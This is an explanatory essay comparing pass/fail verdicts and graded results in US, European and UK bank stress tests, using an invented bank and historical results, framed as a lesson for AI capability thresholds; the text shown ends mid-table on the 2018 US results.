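# Pass/fail verdicts and graded results in bank stress tests, and what they suggest for AI capability thresholds

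## How a bank stress test works and what its result can look like

A bank stress test estimates how much money a bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession and how much capital it would have left. Supervisors in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, China and several other places run such tests on their large banks, and they have reported the results in two formats. One is a pass/fail verdict on whether the bank stayed above a fixed pass mark. The other is a graded result, usually the capital ratio the bank would have left, with no official line between good and bad. The European Banking Authority, the EU agency that coordinates the European tests, dropped its pass mark after 2014. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, used to approve or reject large banks' plans to pay shareholders. In 2020 it began setting each bank's capital requirement based on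 its test result instead.

Companies that build AI systems face a related choice. Some test new models for dangerous abilities and have defined capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards or stop. Such a threshold works much like a pass mark, and bank supervisors have been trying out pass marks and alternatives since 2009.

### Capital and the CET1 ratio

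A bank funds most of its loans with borrowed money, mainly deposits and bonds. Shareholders supply the rest, which is the bank's capital. Capital is what the bank owns minus what it owes, not a reserve of cash, although bankers speak of "holding" it. When borrowers default, the bank owns less but owes as much as before, so its capital shrinks. Depositors lose money only after the capital is gone. Common shares and retained earnings are the best capital for absorbing these losses, and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, 2017) ranks them as the highest quality. Regulators call this capital common equity tier 1, or CET1.

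How much a bank needs depends on what it owns. Regulators therefore measure capital against risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky assets count in full and safe ones count for less or for nothing. In the United States, as the Levy Economics Institute explains in *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026), Treasury securities count at 0%, most mortgages at 50% and most corporate loans at 100%. Here is the sum for an invented bank, Alder Bank:

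| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury securities | $40 billion | 0% | $0 |
| Mortgages | $80 billion | 50% | $40 billion |
| Corporate loans | $60 billion | 100% | $60 billion |
| Total | $180 billion | | $100 billion |

Alder owes its depositors and bondholders $168 billion, which leaves $12 billion of capital. We assume all of it is CET1, so Alder's CET1 ratio is 12 divided by 100, or 12%. The international minimum in the BIS's *Calculation of minimum risk-based capital requirements* is 4.5%.

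Alder looks comfortable, but risk weights are backward-looking. Regulators base a mortgage's weight on losses over some past period, as Tarullo (2024) points out in *Reconsidering the Regulatory Uses of Stress Testing*. (Daniel Tarullo oversaw bank supervision on the Federal Reserve's board from 2009 to 2017.) With a stress test, a supervisor can work out what a nationwide fall in house prices would do to the mortgages a bank holds today.

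### From scenario to consequence

The tester, meaning the body that runs the test and announces the result, starts from an adverse scenario. In the scenario for its 2026 test, the Federal Reserve (2026) had unemployment rising to 10%, house prices falling by 30%, commercial property prices by 39% and share prices by 58%. The scenario is not a forecast. The Federal Reserve raises unemployment to at least 10% whatever its starting level, so the hypothetical downturn is steepest when the economy is strong. In September 2026 the board voted 6 to 1 to seek public comment on scenarios and models every year, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*.

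The next step is to estimate the bank's losses and income. The Federal Reserve (2026) runs its own models on data that the banks supply, while in Europe the banks submit figures and supervisors check them. *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (Federal Reserve, 2026) gives average loss rates of 1.5% on ordinary home mortgages and 9% on commercial and industrial loans. At those rates, Alder would lose $1.2 billion on its mortgages and $5.4 billion on its corporate loans, or $6.6 billion in all. If it also earns $0.5 billion a quarter before loan losses, it would earn $4.5 billion over the nine quarters that the US test covers.

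The timing of the losses and earnings matters a good deal. If $6 billion of the losses hit in the first year, when Alder earns only $2 billion, its capital drops from $12 billion to $8 billion and its ratio to 8%. (This leaves out taxes and dividends and keeps risk-weighted assets at $100 billion.) By the ninth quarter the ratio is back up to 9.9%. The Federal Reserve looks at the lowest point, 8%, because later profits can't help a bank that has already failed. The combined ratio of the 32 banks in the 2026 test followed a similar path, falling from 12.8% to 11.2% and then recovering to 12.7%.

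The tester then has to decide what to publish. The Federal Reserve was divided over this in the early days of the Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review (CCAR), its yearly review of large banks' capital plans, which began in 2011. Tarullo recalls that some staff feared investors and depositors would pull back from any bank that publicly fell short. Others replied that the public would not trust the tests without bank-by-bank results, and that a weak bank could always cut its payments to shareholders. The board decided to publish each bank's results. Tarullo thinks the fear of runs proved wrong, though banks that "failed" did sometimes see their share prices fall. He was the governor in charge at the time, so he is partly judging his own policy.

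The last step is to decide what the result means for the bank. Under CCAR, each bank submitted a plan for dividends and share buybacks, and the Federal Reserve subtracted the planned payments before finding the bank's lowest ratio. Suppose Alder planned to pay out $4 billion in the first year and nothing after that. Its lowest ratio would then be 4%, below the 4.5% minimum eventually used in CCAR. The Federal Reserve would normally object, and Alder would have to reduce the payouts and resubmit its plan. If Alder instead planned to pay out $3 billion, its lowest ratio would be 5% and the Federal Reserve would approve the plan. So a bank that wasn't weak could still fail CCAR by asking to pay out too much.

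### Score, verdict and consequence

Alder's 8% is a score. The verdict is what the tester announces about the score, and the consequence is what the bank or its supervisor then has to do. These are three separate choices, and each can have two possible values or many. They are easy to confuse because a bank that "fails" seems to get all of them at once.

The result of a stress test can be a graded score, such as a capital ratio, or a binary one. Tarullo recalls that in 2009 many of the largest US banks needed days to add up their exposure to a single important trading partner. A test of whether a bank can do this within one day would give a yes or no.

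If the pass mark is 4.5%, Alder passes, and so does a weaker bank whose lowest ratio is 4.6%, even though the two are 3.4 percentage points apart. A third bank, whose lowest ratio is 4.4%, fails. It is 0.2 points below the second bank, a gap that is probably smaller than the error in any projection of loan losses. If the tester publishes only the ratios, readers can see these gaps, but they have no official standard for how much capital is enough.

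The consequences of a stress test can also be all-or-nothing or graded. An objection to a bank's capital plan is all-or-nothing. The stress capital buffer, an extra capital requirement the Federal Reserve has used since October 2020, grows with the projected fall in the bank's capital ratio.

A single test can report its results in more than one format. In June 2026 the Federal Reserve published the lowest capital ratio for every bank, from 6.7% at First Citizens to 32.2% at Charles Schwab. Its announcement also opened with something very like a pass, calling large banks "well positioned to weather a severe recession", and added that all 32 had stayed above their minimum (Federal Reserve, 2026). The results had no effect on capital requirements, because the board had voted in February to leave them unchanged until 2027.

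### The US test of 2009

The first US test of this kind, the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program, took place during a banking crisis. Investors could not tell which banks faced the worst mortgage losses, and they "assumed the worst", as Barr (2025) put it in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*. Michael Barr, now a Federal Reserve governor, was at the Treasury at the time. Supervisors normally kept their findings about individual banks confidential, but they published the findings from this test.

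The test covered the 19 largest US bank holding companies, which held two-thirds of the banking system's assets. Supervisors estimated that the banks would lose about $600 billion over two years in the adverse scenario, with a loss rate on loans higher than in the worst years of the 1930s (Federal Reserve, *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, 2009). They then calculated how much more capital each bank would need to end 2010 with common equity of at least 4% of risk-weighted assets and a broader measure of capital of at least 6%.

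Nine of the 19 banks needed no more capital. The other ten were short by a total of $185 billion based on their accounts for the end of 2008, and by $75 billion after supervisors allowed for the steps the banks had taken and their earnings since then. This adjustment reduced Citigroup's shortfall from $92.6 billion to $5.5 billion. Supervisors published a figure for each bank, including $33.9 billion for Bank of America, $13.7 billion for Wells Fargo and $0.6 billion for PNC, so readers could see which banks fell short and by how much.

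The ten banks had six months to raise the capital, and nine raised it from private sources. Bank shares recovered after the announcement. Barr calls the exercise "remarkably successful", and Tarullo also credits it with helping to restore confidence. The format's contribution is hard to judge because the government was ready to provide capital if private investors would not, and Barr gives that backstop a large share of the credit.

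### What changed when the formats changed

The later tests are easiest to compare side by side.

| Test | Published verdict | Consequence | Detail published for each bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, 2014 | Binary: above or below a CET1 ratio of 5.5% | A shortfall in euros for banks below the mark; supervisors choose the remedy | Up to 12,000 data points |
| Europe, 2016 | Graded: ratios with no pass mark | Graded: helps supervisors set Pillar 2 guidance, extra capital they expect but do not strictly require | Over 16,000 data points |
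| United States, before 2020 | Binary: objection to the capital plan or none | Binary: the bank carries out its plan or has to revise it | Capital ratios, and losses by type of asset |
| United States, since 2020 | Graded: ratios with no formal pass or fail | Graded: stress capital buffer of at least 2.5% of risk-weighted assets | Capital ratios, income, and losses by type of asset |

The score is a projected capital ratio in every row of the table, and the last column hardly changes. In 2014, when 24 of 123 banks fell below the pass mark, the European Banking Authority promised "unparalleled transparency" in *EBA publishes 2014 EU-wide stress test results* (2014). The data covered each bank's capital, risk-weighted assets, profits and holdings of government debt, according to the authority's *EU-wide stress testing 2014* (2014). The 2016 test had no pass mark and provided about a third more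 data per bank, according to the authority's *EBA publishes 2016 EU-wide stress test results* (2016). An analyst could rank the banks in 2014 and could apply the old 5.5% pass mark to the 2016 ratios. In CCAR, the Federal Reserve likewise published each bank's estimated losses for every major class of assets alongside its objections.

The reforms changed the verdict and the consequence much more than the data. Because the verdict and the consequence changed together in both the US and Europe, it is hard to tell which one caused any later change in how investors or banks behaved. In Europe, the number of banks tested also fell, from 123 to 51.

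The rest of the evidence bears on two questions. The first is how the format of a stress test's result affects what people learn from it. If the numbers are already public, a pass/fail verdict might add nothing, or it might add the supervisor's view of how much capital is enough, which a table of ratios doesn't show.

The second is how the format affects the pressure on the tester. A supervisor who would have to announce that a large bank had failed may be tempted to soften the scenario until every bank passes, and a bank just below the mark has a strong reason to push for that. Grading may not relieve the pressure. If each tenth of a point of projected loss can raise a bank's capital requirement, the bank has reason to dispute it. In December 2024, as Barr recounts, bank trade associations sued the Federal Reserve over the test's role in setting those requirements.

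## How the European Banking Authority dropped its pass mark

European supervisors set a pass mark in the 2010, 2011 and 2014 stress tests and published each bank's result. They have set no pass mark in any EU-wide test since. We can't use the failure counts below to judge whether European banks were getting better or worse, because the supervisors changed the mark, the definition of capital and the list of banks each time.

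| Year | Pass mark in the adverse scenario | Banks tested | Banks below it | Combined shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Tier 1 ratio of 6% | 91 | 7 | €3.5 billion |
| 2011 | Core Tier 1 ratio of 5% | 90 | 8 | €2.5 billion |
| 2014 | CET1 ratio of 5.5% | 123 | 24 | €24.6 billion |

### The tests of 2010 and 2011

The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS), the forerunner of the European Banking Authority (EBA), ran the 2010 stress test. It assessed banks on their Tier 1 ratio, which counts some hybrids of shares and debt as well as common equity. The legal minimum was 4% and the pass mark was 6%. In its press release, CEBS (2010) described the pass mark as a benchmark "solely for the purpose of this stress test exercise" and said it should not be read as a new minimum. CEBS also referred there to banks that had "failed to meet the threshold".

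Seven banks failed: five Spanish savings banks, Hypo Real Estate of Germany and the Agricultural Bank of Greece. Another 20 finished between 6% and 7%, according to the BIS's *EU bank stress tests*, and critics thought the test too easy. They could soon point to Ireland, whose two largest banks had passed in July 2010. That November, the Irish government, which had been supporting its banks, needed an international rescue.

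The EBA took over in 2011 and used a tougher definition of capital, called Core Tier 1, which consisted of common equity plus instruments that governments had bought to support banks during the crisis. The test started from banks' accounts for the end of 2010, but the EBA also counted any capital they raised by the end of April 2011, which gave them a chance to improve their results before it announced them.

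On the end-of-2010 accounts alone, 20 banks fell below 5%, with a combined shortfall of €26.8 billion, according to the EBA's *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* (2011). With the new capital included, eight banks fell short, by a combined €2.5 billion. All three Irish banks in the test went from below 4% to above 7%.

Andrea Enria, the EBA's first chair, told reporters in *Publication of the 2011 EU-wide Stress Test Results* (2011) that the test was not about "simply passing or failing". But he also said that banks had acted early "to ensure they passed the test", and that he had noticed a cluster of board meetings in the days before the April deadline. The banks in the test raised about €50 billion in the four months to that deadline. This is probably the best evidence for the European pass mark, although a sovereign debt crisis was under way and some banks would have needed the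 capital anyway.

Sixteen banks finished between 5% and 6%, just above the pass mark, and only four between 4% and 5%. Capital raised to get over the mark explains little of this gap, because 14 banks were already in the upper band, and five in the lower one, before the new capital was counted.

Although the verdict was pass/fail, the EBA also recommended that supervisors make some passing banks strengthen their capital, namely those just above 5% that held a lot of debt from troubled governments. These banks had until April 2012, while those below 5% had until the end of 2011.

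National supervisors disputed the eight failures, saying the banks would have passed if the EBA had counted later capital measures and some kinds of capital it did not recognise, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *European Bank Stress Tests* (2011). Agence Europe's *Barnier says stress tests are earnest and credible* reports that Helaba, a German bank, withdrew because it disagreed with how the EBA was running the test. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed in July 2011 with a capital ratio above 10% but needed a state rescue in October.

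### Two marks and two counts in 2014

To pass the 2014 test, banks had to keep a CET1 ratio of at least 8% in the baseline scenario, which followed ordinary economic forecasts, and 5.5% in the adverse scenario. The adverse pass mark was lower because banks are meant to build up capital in normal times and run it down in a recession. Presenting the results, Vítor Constâncio, vice-president of the European Central Bank (ECB), stressed that 5.5% was well above the 4.5% that the law would require (Constâncio and Nouy, 2014, *Transcript of the comprehensive assessment press conference*).

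The 24 banks below the adverse mark included nine from Italy, three from Greece and three from Cyprus. Sixteen of the 24 also fell below 8% in the baseline scenario, but 15 of those had started below 8%, so the baseline mark mostly identified banks that already had a visible problem. The shortfall of €24.6 billion is based on the worse of the two scenarios for each bank. By the end of September 2014, new capital had reduced it to €9.5 billion at 14 banks, according to the EBA's *Results of 2014 EU-wide stress test* (2014).

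The ECB announced 25 failures on the same day. It was about to start supervising the largest banks in the euro area, and it had combined the stress test with a review of whether banks were valuing their loans correctly. The two authorities tested different sets of banks. The EBA tested 123 across the whole EU and Norway, including only the top company in each banking group. The ECB tested 130 in the euro area alone, including some subsidiaries of foreign groups.

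The extra failure was Liberbank of Spain. Its capital ratio was 9.4% in the baseline scenario and 5.6% in the adverse one, so it narrowly passed the EBA's test. But its starting ratio was 7.8% after the review of its loans, and the ECB's *Aggregate Report on the Comprehensive Assessment* (2014) applied the 8% mark to that figure as well. Reuters' *Twenty-five banks fail Europe's "stress test"* (2014) therefore had to explain why Liberbank was listed as a failure despite passing the EBA's test.

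Other verdicts depended on technical choices that had nothing to do with the severity of the recession:

- **The balance sheet.** Most banks had to assume that they would neither grow nor shrink for three years. On that assumption three Greek banks were short by €8.7 billion. Under the restructuring plans that the European Commission had already approved for them, only one was short, by €0.02 billion.
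- **The definition of capital.** The EU was phasing in stricter rules on what counts as CET1. The pass mark applied to the "transitional" ratio, which follows the phase-in timetable. The EBA also published a "fully loaded" ratio, calculated as if nearly all of the new rules already applied. Allied Irish Banks ended the adverse scenario at 6.9% on the first measure and at minus 3.6% on the second. It passed.

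A careful reader could find all of this in the EBA's report, which listed both ratios for every bank, but not in the list of failures alone.

### Why the EBA dropped the mark

In November 2015, the EBA published a draft method for its next test that included no minimum ratio. Michael Ruck, a banking lawyer at Pinsent Masons, objected in Out-Law's *EBA sets out details of stress test that banks cannot fail* that the purpose of a stress test "must surely include the potential for it to be failed". He also warned that people would be very worried if a bank did fail a test that was supposedly impossible to fail.

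The EBA explained the change in February 2016 by saying that banks had moved to "a more steady-state setting", as Treasury & Risk reported. *2016 EU-wide stress test* (2016), a list of questions and answers that the EBA published with the results, gives the fullest explanation. The 2011 and 2014 tests were meant to find capital shortfalls and make banks fill them at once. After five years of raising capital, banks had an average CET1 ratio above 13%, and the EBA considered a crisis test less relevant. Supervisors would replace the "capital now" approach with an assessment of how each bank planned to stay above its capital requirements in the years ahead.

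Another reason was that a single pass mark doesn't suit bank-by-bank supervision. Every year, supervisors review each bank's risks, management and capital in the EU's Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process, and set requirements that differ between banks. The EBA said it had deliberately left out a threshold so that supervisors could use the results in each bank's review, "although supervisors may use internal benchmarks".

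That last clause weakens the case that the EBA had moved to a fully graded system. A supervisor could still set a threshold at 5.5%, or anywhere else, and treat the banks below it differently, but outsiders would no longer know what the threshold was.

The EBA's main argument was about timing, and by the same logic a pass mark might be right again in the next crisis. It did not argue that pass marks mislead investors or put pressure on supervisors. It may also have had a more practical reason. By early 2016 both the ECB and the Bank of England had called banks well capitalised and said they would not impose significant new capital requirements, so a test that could produce a new list of banks in need of capital would have been awkward.

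### From a published ratio to a private number

Without a pass mark, the route from the score to the consequence has several steps, and the public sees less at each one.

The EBA first publishes each bank's projected ratios and the data behind them. The bank's supervisor then discusses the result with the bank in private. The supervisor is the ECB for the largest euro-area banks and a national authority for the others. The test assumes that a bank takes no action as its losses mount, but a real bank would cut its dividend or sell assets, and the supervisor decides how far to believe the bank's claims about such measures.

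The supervisor then compares the adjusted result with the bank's capital plan and requirements. Outsiders could not really make this comparison in 2016, because supervisors were revising the requirements that year and the EBA warned that any figures already public might not be relevant.

Finally, the supervisor decides what to do. It can ask the bank to change its dividend plans or strategy, tell it to manage its risks better, or raise its binding requirement if the test reveals an imminent threat to its solvency. In most cases the EBA expected supervisors to set Pillar 2 guidance, which is not binding. The EBA explained how the guidance would work in a press release on 1 July 2016, four weeks before the results. EBA (2016) called the guidance a "tool to address the quantitative outcomes of the stress test".

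Suppose Alder Bank, the invented bank from earlier, is in Europe. It has to meet the general minimum of 4.5%, an extra 1.5% for risks specific to it and a buffer of 2.5%, which add up to 8.5%. Its supervisor then uses the stress test to set guidance of another 1%, so Alder should normally have a CET1 ratio of at least 9.5%.

If the ratio slips to 9%, Alder has missed its guidance. The supervisor will want to know why and can step in if Alder refuses to act, but Alder can keep paying dividends. If the ratio slips to 8%, Alder is using up part of its buffer, and EU law automatically limits its dividends and bonuses. Investors watch this limit, called the Maximum Distributable Amount, because it also affects payments on some bonds. The EBA kept guidance out of the calculation, so a bad stress test does not by itself bring Alder closer to the limit.

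Since 2020 the ECB has published the binding extra requirement for each bank it supervises, but only averages for the guidance. An investor can therefore look up thousands of figures about a bank's test results, but can see the one figure that records the supervisor's judgement of those results only if the bank discloses it.

The ECB later made this last step more systematic. In 2021 it first sorted banks into four groups according to how far their CET1 ratios fell in the adverse scenario, and each group had its own range of possible guidance. Supervisors then chose a figure for each bank, normally within that range, after considering the bank's circumstances. This is a compromise between a formula and pure judgement. A slightly larger fall can still put a bank in a higher group, but a supervisor can limit the resulting increase in guidance by choosing a figure near the bottom of the new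 range.

Banks also rank differently by how far their capital ratios fell than by where those ratios ended up. In the 2016 test, NRW.BANK, a German public development bank, lost 7.4 percentage points and finished at 35.4%. Commerzbank lost less, 6.4 points, but was the weaker bank because it finished at 7.4%.

### The press brings back 5.5%

The EBA published the 2016 results on the evening of Friday 29 July, after the markets had closed. Monte dei Paschi di Siena, Italy's third-largest lender and the oldest bank in the world, had by far the worst result. Its transitional CET1 ratio fell from 12.01% to minus 2.23%, according to the EBA's *2016 EU-Wide Stress Test Results* (2016), meaning that losses in the scenario would have exceeded its capital. Less than an hour before the announcement, the bank had confirmed a plan to raise €5 billion and get rid of its bad loans. In its statement, Monte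 dei Paschi (2016) accepted the result and pointed out that the test had no pass/fail threshold.

Journalists still wrote about banks failing the stress test after the EBA dropped its pass mark. The Irish Times' *AIB performs poorly in latest European bank stress test* noted that the EBA had abandoned its pass marks and, in the same sentence, called Monte dei Paschi "the clear failure". Business Insider thought it obvious that the bank would have failed any pass mark by a wide margin. Other journalists ranked the banks, and Euronews' *Italy's Monte dei Paschi bank among poor performers* (2016) carried a Bloomberg list of the 11 worst performers.

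Jones and MacAskill (2016), in *No clean bill of health for EU banks in stress test*, reported for Reuters that analysts had "informally set a basic pass mark of 5.5 percent", the mark used in the 2014 test. They also mentioned a second unofficial line at 7%, a level at which certain bank bonds typically lose value to replenish the bank's capital. Banco Popular of Spain, Bank of Ireland and Raiffeisen of Austria all fell below 7%.

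Without an official mark, there was also no official answer to which banks had failed, and unofficial counts differed. Jones and MacAskill named two banks below 5.5%, Monte dei Paschi and Allied Irish Banks, while the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal counted only Monte dei Paschi. The difference comes from two definitions of capital. Allied Irish had a fully loaded ratio of 4.31% but a transitional ratio of 7.39%. The EBA had applied its 2014 mark to the transitional ratio, so by that measure Allied Irish would have passed.

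The old 5.5% pass mark was not an especially good guide to which banks were in trouble. Both the mark and the ranking would have correctly identified Monte dei Paschi as weak. Its plan to raise capital collapsed in December 2016, and the Italian state took it over the following year. But Banco Popular finished well above the old mark, at 7.01% on the transitional measure and 6.62% on the fully loaded one. In June 2017, as depositors were pulling out their money, the EU's authority for failing banks sold Popular to Santander for €1. The stress test measured capital and did not simulate a run, so it could have missed this with or without a pass mark. Still, the published ratios put Popular near the bottom of the table.

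The EBA has set no pass mark since then, in tests that covered 48 banks in 2018, 50 in 2021, 70 in 2023 and 64 in 2025. The average fully loaded ratio at the end of the adverse scenario was 10.1% in 2018, 10.2% in 2021, 10.4% in 2023 and about 12% in 2025. Monte dei Paschi's ratio again ended the scenario below zero in 2021. The later section on data from banks and markets discusses studies of how share prices and banks' models responded to these rounds.

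### Too soft, or too hard to read?

GlobalCapital's *Stress tests are too relaxed* argued that the 2016 test did not go far enough to show anything meaningful about European banks, and that without a threshold the results would be "much harder to understand". The results would even be difficult to relate to the annual supervisory review, it argued, because the ECB had not yet put numbers on its guidance.

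The EBA said that publishing the ratios "enables market participants to make their own assessments". The reaction to the results partly supports this. Journalists and analysts identified the weakest banks within hours and broadly agreed on which they were, but they couldn't tell whether a supervisor would consider a ratio of 7% good enough for a particular bank.

The adverse scenario in 2016 was not obviously milder than the one in 2014. It left the EU economy 7.1% smaller than in the baseline after three years, compared with 7.0% in 2014. The average CET1 ratio fell by 3.8 percentage points, compared with 2.6 in 2014, partly because the EBA now included fines and legal settlements. GlobalCapital acknowledged that the EBA had made the test tougher but objected that negative interest rates, one of the main threats to banks' profits at the time, appeared only in the shocks to assets in trading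 books. Analysts at the investment bank KBW thought the scenarios were not far from what investors already feared.

The choice of banks mattered more. The EBA restricted the 2016 test to banks with at least €30 billion in assets, so that they would be easier to compare, and left smaller banks to their supervisors. No Greek or Portuguese bank took part. Of the 24 banks that had fallen below the mark in 2014, only Monte dei Paschi and Banco Popolare were tested again in 2016. Alvarez & Marsal compared one failure in 2016 with 25 in 2014, but much of that drop came from leaving out banks that had failed in 2014.

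The European Court of Auditors, which checks the work of EU bodies, repeated both complaints in a 2019 report on the previous year's test. It found that the scenario was too mild in some respects, and that some countries with weaker economies and banks faced gentler shocks than stronger ones. It credited the EBA with publishing an unparalleled amount of data, but thought the EBA had left out some of the most important information, including how much capital each bank was required to have and how many banks would have fallen below that level. This is a more precise version of GlobalCapital's complaint. The auditors did not ask for the old 5.5% pass mark back, but the missing figures would have let readers judge each bank against its own requirement. The ECB's decision to publish binding requirements from 2020 made this partly possible.

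Mario Quagliariello, an economist at the EBA, had a different worry in *Are Stress Tests Beauty Contests?* (2019), which looked at what happens when banks calculate their own results and then see them published next to their competitors'. Each bank wants to look better than the others, so it has a reason to make its projected losses as small as the rules allow. Supervisors then have to spend time pushing the estimates back up. The bank learns little about its own weaknesses, because it has treated the exercise as a competition.

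This argument suggests that banks still have an incentive to look good after a pass mark is removed. A bank safely above a pass mark gains little from another tenth of a point, but in a ranking even the strongest bank can gain from one. However, a bank near the old pass mark had much more at stake, and the beauty contest also existed before 2016, because the EBA was already publishing every bank's ratios. Quagliariello was criticising the publication of results based on banks' own estimates, a problem that a pass mark would not fix.

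One answer is to separate the two purposes. In 2020 the EBA suggested a test with a "supervisory leg", which supervisors would control and use to set guidance, and a "bank leg", in which banks could present their own view of the same scenario. It did not adopt the full plan, but it has stopped banks from doing some of the calculations themselves, starting with fee income in the 2023 test.

The Bank of England gives each bank a clear verdict without using a single pass mark for all of them. It publishes each bank's lowest capital ratio next to a hurdle based on that bank's own minimum requirements. A bank that falls short normally has to strengthen its capital. Supervisors use their judgement, not a formula, to set the size of each bank's buffer, and they keep the figure confidential. In July 2016, Royal Bank of Scotland finished the EBA's test with a capital ratio of 8.08% and received no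 official verdict. That November, it missed its hurdle in the Bank of England's test and had to produce a new capital plan. The two tests used different scenarios, so the format alone does not explain the contrast. The Bank of England has since moved from a full test every year to one every second year, but it kept the hurdle, and all seven banks it tested in 2025 cleared theirs.

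## How the Federal Reserve used and ended its objections to capital plans

The Federal Reserve could reject a large bank's capital plan on two grounds, which it gave up about a year apart. It made a quantitative objection when a bank's projected capital fell below a required minimum, and a qualitative objection when it did not trust the bank's planning, data or controls, however much capital the bank had. After 2014 every rejection in CCAR was qualitative, so the banks that "failed the stress test" in those years had all kept enough capital in the hypothetical recession.

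### The two grounds for an objection

By 2018 the quantitative assessment had five pass marks. Three were minimum capital ratios: 4.5% for CET1, and 6% and 8% for two broader measures, Tier 1 and total capital. The other two were minimum leverage ratios, which compare capital with assets without using risk weights, so a Treasury bond counts as much as a corporate loan. The minimum was 4% for the ordinary leverage ratio and 3% for a supplementary one. The supplementary ratio also counts some commitments that are not on the balance sheet, and it applied only to the largest and most international banks. According to the Federal Reserve's *Quantitative Assessment Framework and Summary of Results*, falling below any one of these minimums in any quarter was enough for an objection.

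The Federal Reserve could object to a capital plan on qualitative grounds partly to protect against having chosen the wrong scenario. Tarullo explains that many conceivable crises would hit particular banks much harder than the one in the test. A bank that can't measure its own risks could do well in the test and badly in the next crisis.

Supervisors rated each bank's practices in six areas: governance, risk management, internal controls, capital policy, scenario design and methods for projecting losses. Committees of senior staff checked that the ratings were consistent across banks, and the board made the final decision, as the Federal Reserve's *Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review 2018* (2018) explains. This process turned graded ratings into a binary verdict, but the Federal Reserve published no threshold for which sets of ratings were good enough.

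The Federal Reserve published examples of past weaknesses. In one, a bank estimated its total losses largely by hand and made fundamental errors. In another, a bank based its own scenario too heavily on the last financial crisis, although its business had changed since then. But the Federal Reserve's *Qualitative Assessment Framework, Process, and Summary of Results* says that none of these weaknesses had led to an objection on its own. A bank could only guess how close it was to a qualitative objection, though it could estimate this for a quantitative one.

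After either kind of objection, a bank needed the Federal Reserve's written permission to pay any dividends or buy back any shares. It could submit a new plan before the next year's test but did not have to. In practice, the Federal Reserve usually let banks keep paying what they had paid before. For example, it rejected Citigroup's plan in 2012 but let the bank continue its existing dividend, as Insurance Journal (2012) reported. A rejected bank lost its planned increase and faced some public embarrassment. A rejection also limited how much capital the US unit of a foreign bank could send to its parent.

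The Federal Reserve also had a middle option, the conditional non-objection, which let a bank make payouts but required it to fix a weakness, often by submitting a new plan within months. After Morgan Stanley received a conditional non-objection in 2016, Gandel (2016) argued in *Why the Bank Stress Tests Don't Really Matter* that the penalty for not fully passing was "essentially nil".

### Nine years of decisions

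The foreign names in this table refer to the banks' US units.

| Year | Banks | Quantitative objections | Qualitative objections | Conditional approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 19 | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| 2012 | 19 | 4 (Ally, Citigroup, MetLife, SunTrust) | None announced | None announced |
| 2013 | 18 | 1 (Ally) | 1 (BB&T) | 2 (Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase) |
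| 2014 | 30 | 1 (Zions) | 4 (Citigroup, HSBC, RBS Citizens, Santander) | 0 |
| 2015 | 31 | 0 | 2 (Deutsche Bank, Santander) | 1 (Bank of America) |
| 2016 | 33 | 0 | 2 (Deutsche Bank, Santander) | 1 (Morgan Stanley) |
| 2017 | 34 | 0 | 0 | 1 (Capital One) |
| 2018 | 35 | 0 | 1 (Deutsche Bank) | 3 (Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, State Street) |
| 2019 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 1 (Credit Suisse) |

In the first year, the Federal Reserve (2011) discussed its decisions privately with the banks that had asked to pay out more. A few days later, Bank of America disclosed that the Federal Reserve had objected to its planned dividend increase. The four banks in the 2012 row are those whose projected capital fell below a minimum. Citigroup was among them, which "stunned many industry watchers", according to the Associated Press (2012).

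From 2013 on, the Federal Reserve rejected 12 plans, and only two of those banks, Ally and Zions, had fallen short on capital. In 2014 it objected to four plans on qualitative grounds and one on quantitative grounds (Federal Reserve, 2014). In 2015 it made only qualitative objections (Federal Reserve, 2015), and it never made a quantitative one again. Eight of the nine qualitative objections after 2013 went to the US units of foreign banks, and the other went to Citigroup.

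The shift happened partly because banks had much more capital. The combined common equity ratio of the banks in the 2018 test had risen from 5.2% in early 2009 to 12.3% at the end of 2017, according to the Federal Reserve (2018). But banks could still ask to pay out too much, so quantitative objections probably became rare mainly because the Federal Reserve had started warning banks.

### The second chance

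From 2013, the Federal Reserve showed each bank a preliminary estimate of its capital ratios and let the bank reduce its planned payouts once before announcing the results. Bankers called this a mulligan, the term for a free second shot in informal golf.

Alder Bank, the invented bank from earlier, would fail with its planned payout of $4 billion. With a second chance, it learns its preliminary result, cuts the payout to $3.4 billion, ends at 4.6% and passes.

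A pass had meant that a bank's own plan would leave it with enough capital. After this change, it could also mean that the bank had proposed paying out too much and then agreed to revise its plan. The Star's *US Fed slashes dividend plans of large Wall Street banks* (2015) reported that Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Morgan Stanley all passed this way that year. The second chance also gave banks a reason to propose large payouts, because a bank that asked for too much could cut its payout until it just cleared the minimum, but one that asked for too little missed the chance to pay its shareholders more.

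The Federal Reserve limited the loss of information in a pass by publishing each bank's capital ratios before and after it cut its planned payouts. Investors could see which banks had planned to pay out too much, and by how much. Those banks suffered some embarrassment, but the Federal Reserve put no further restriction on them.

The second chance also made the consequence less all-or-nothing. The quantitative verdict was still pass or fail, but a bank that was slightly short now had to give up only a small part of its payout, and larger shortfalls required larger cuts, much as they would under a graded system.

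### The 2018 results

The Federal Reserve announced on 28 June 2018 that it had not objected to 34 of 35 banks' capital plans. Three of those 34 banks had finished below at least one minimum. Their results are shown below with those of two banks that used the second chance successfully and the one bank that failed. An arrow shows the change after a bank reduced its payouts.

| Bank | Leverage ratio (minimum 4%) | CET1 ratio (minimum 4.5%) | Decision |
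|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 3.8% → 3.9% | 4.6% → 4.8% | Conditional non-objection |
| Morgan Stanley | 3.2% → 3.4% | 5.0% → 5.5% | Conditional non-objection |
| State Street | 3.5% | 4.0% | Conditional non-objection |
| JPMorgan Chase | 3.9% → 4.1% | 4.9% → 5.0% | Non-objection |
| M&T | 4.2% → 5.0% | 4.0% → 4.9% | Non-objection |
| Deutsche Bank's US unit | 5.7% | 12.2% | Qualitative objection |

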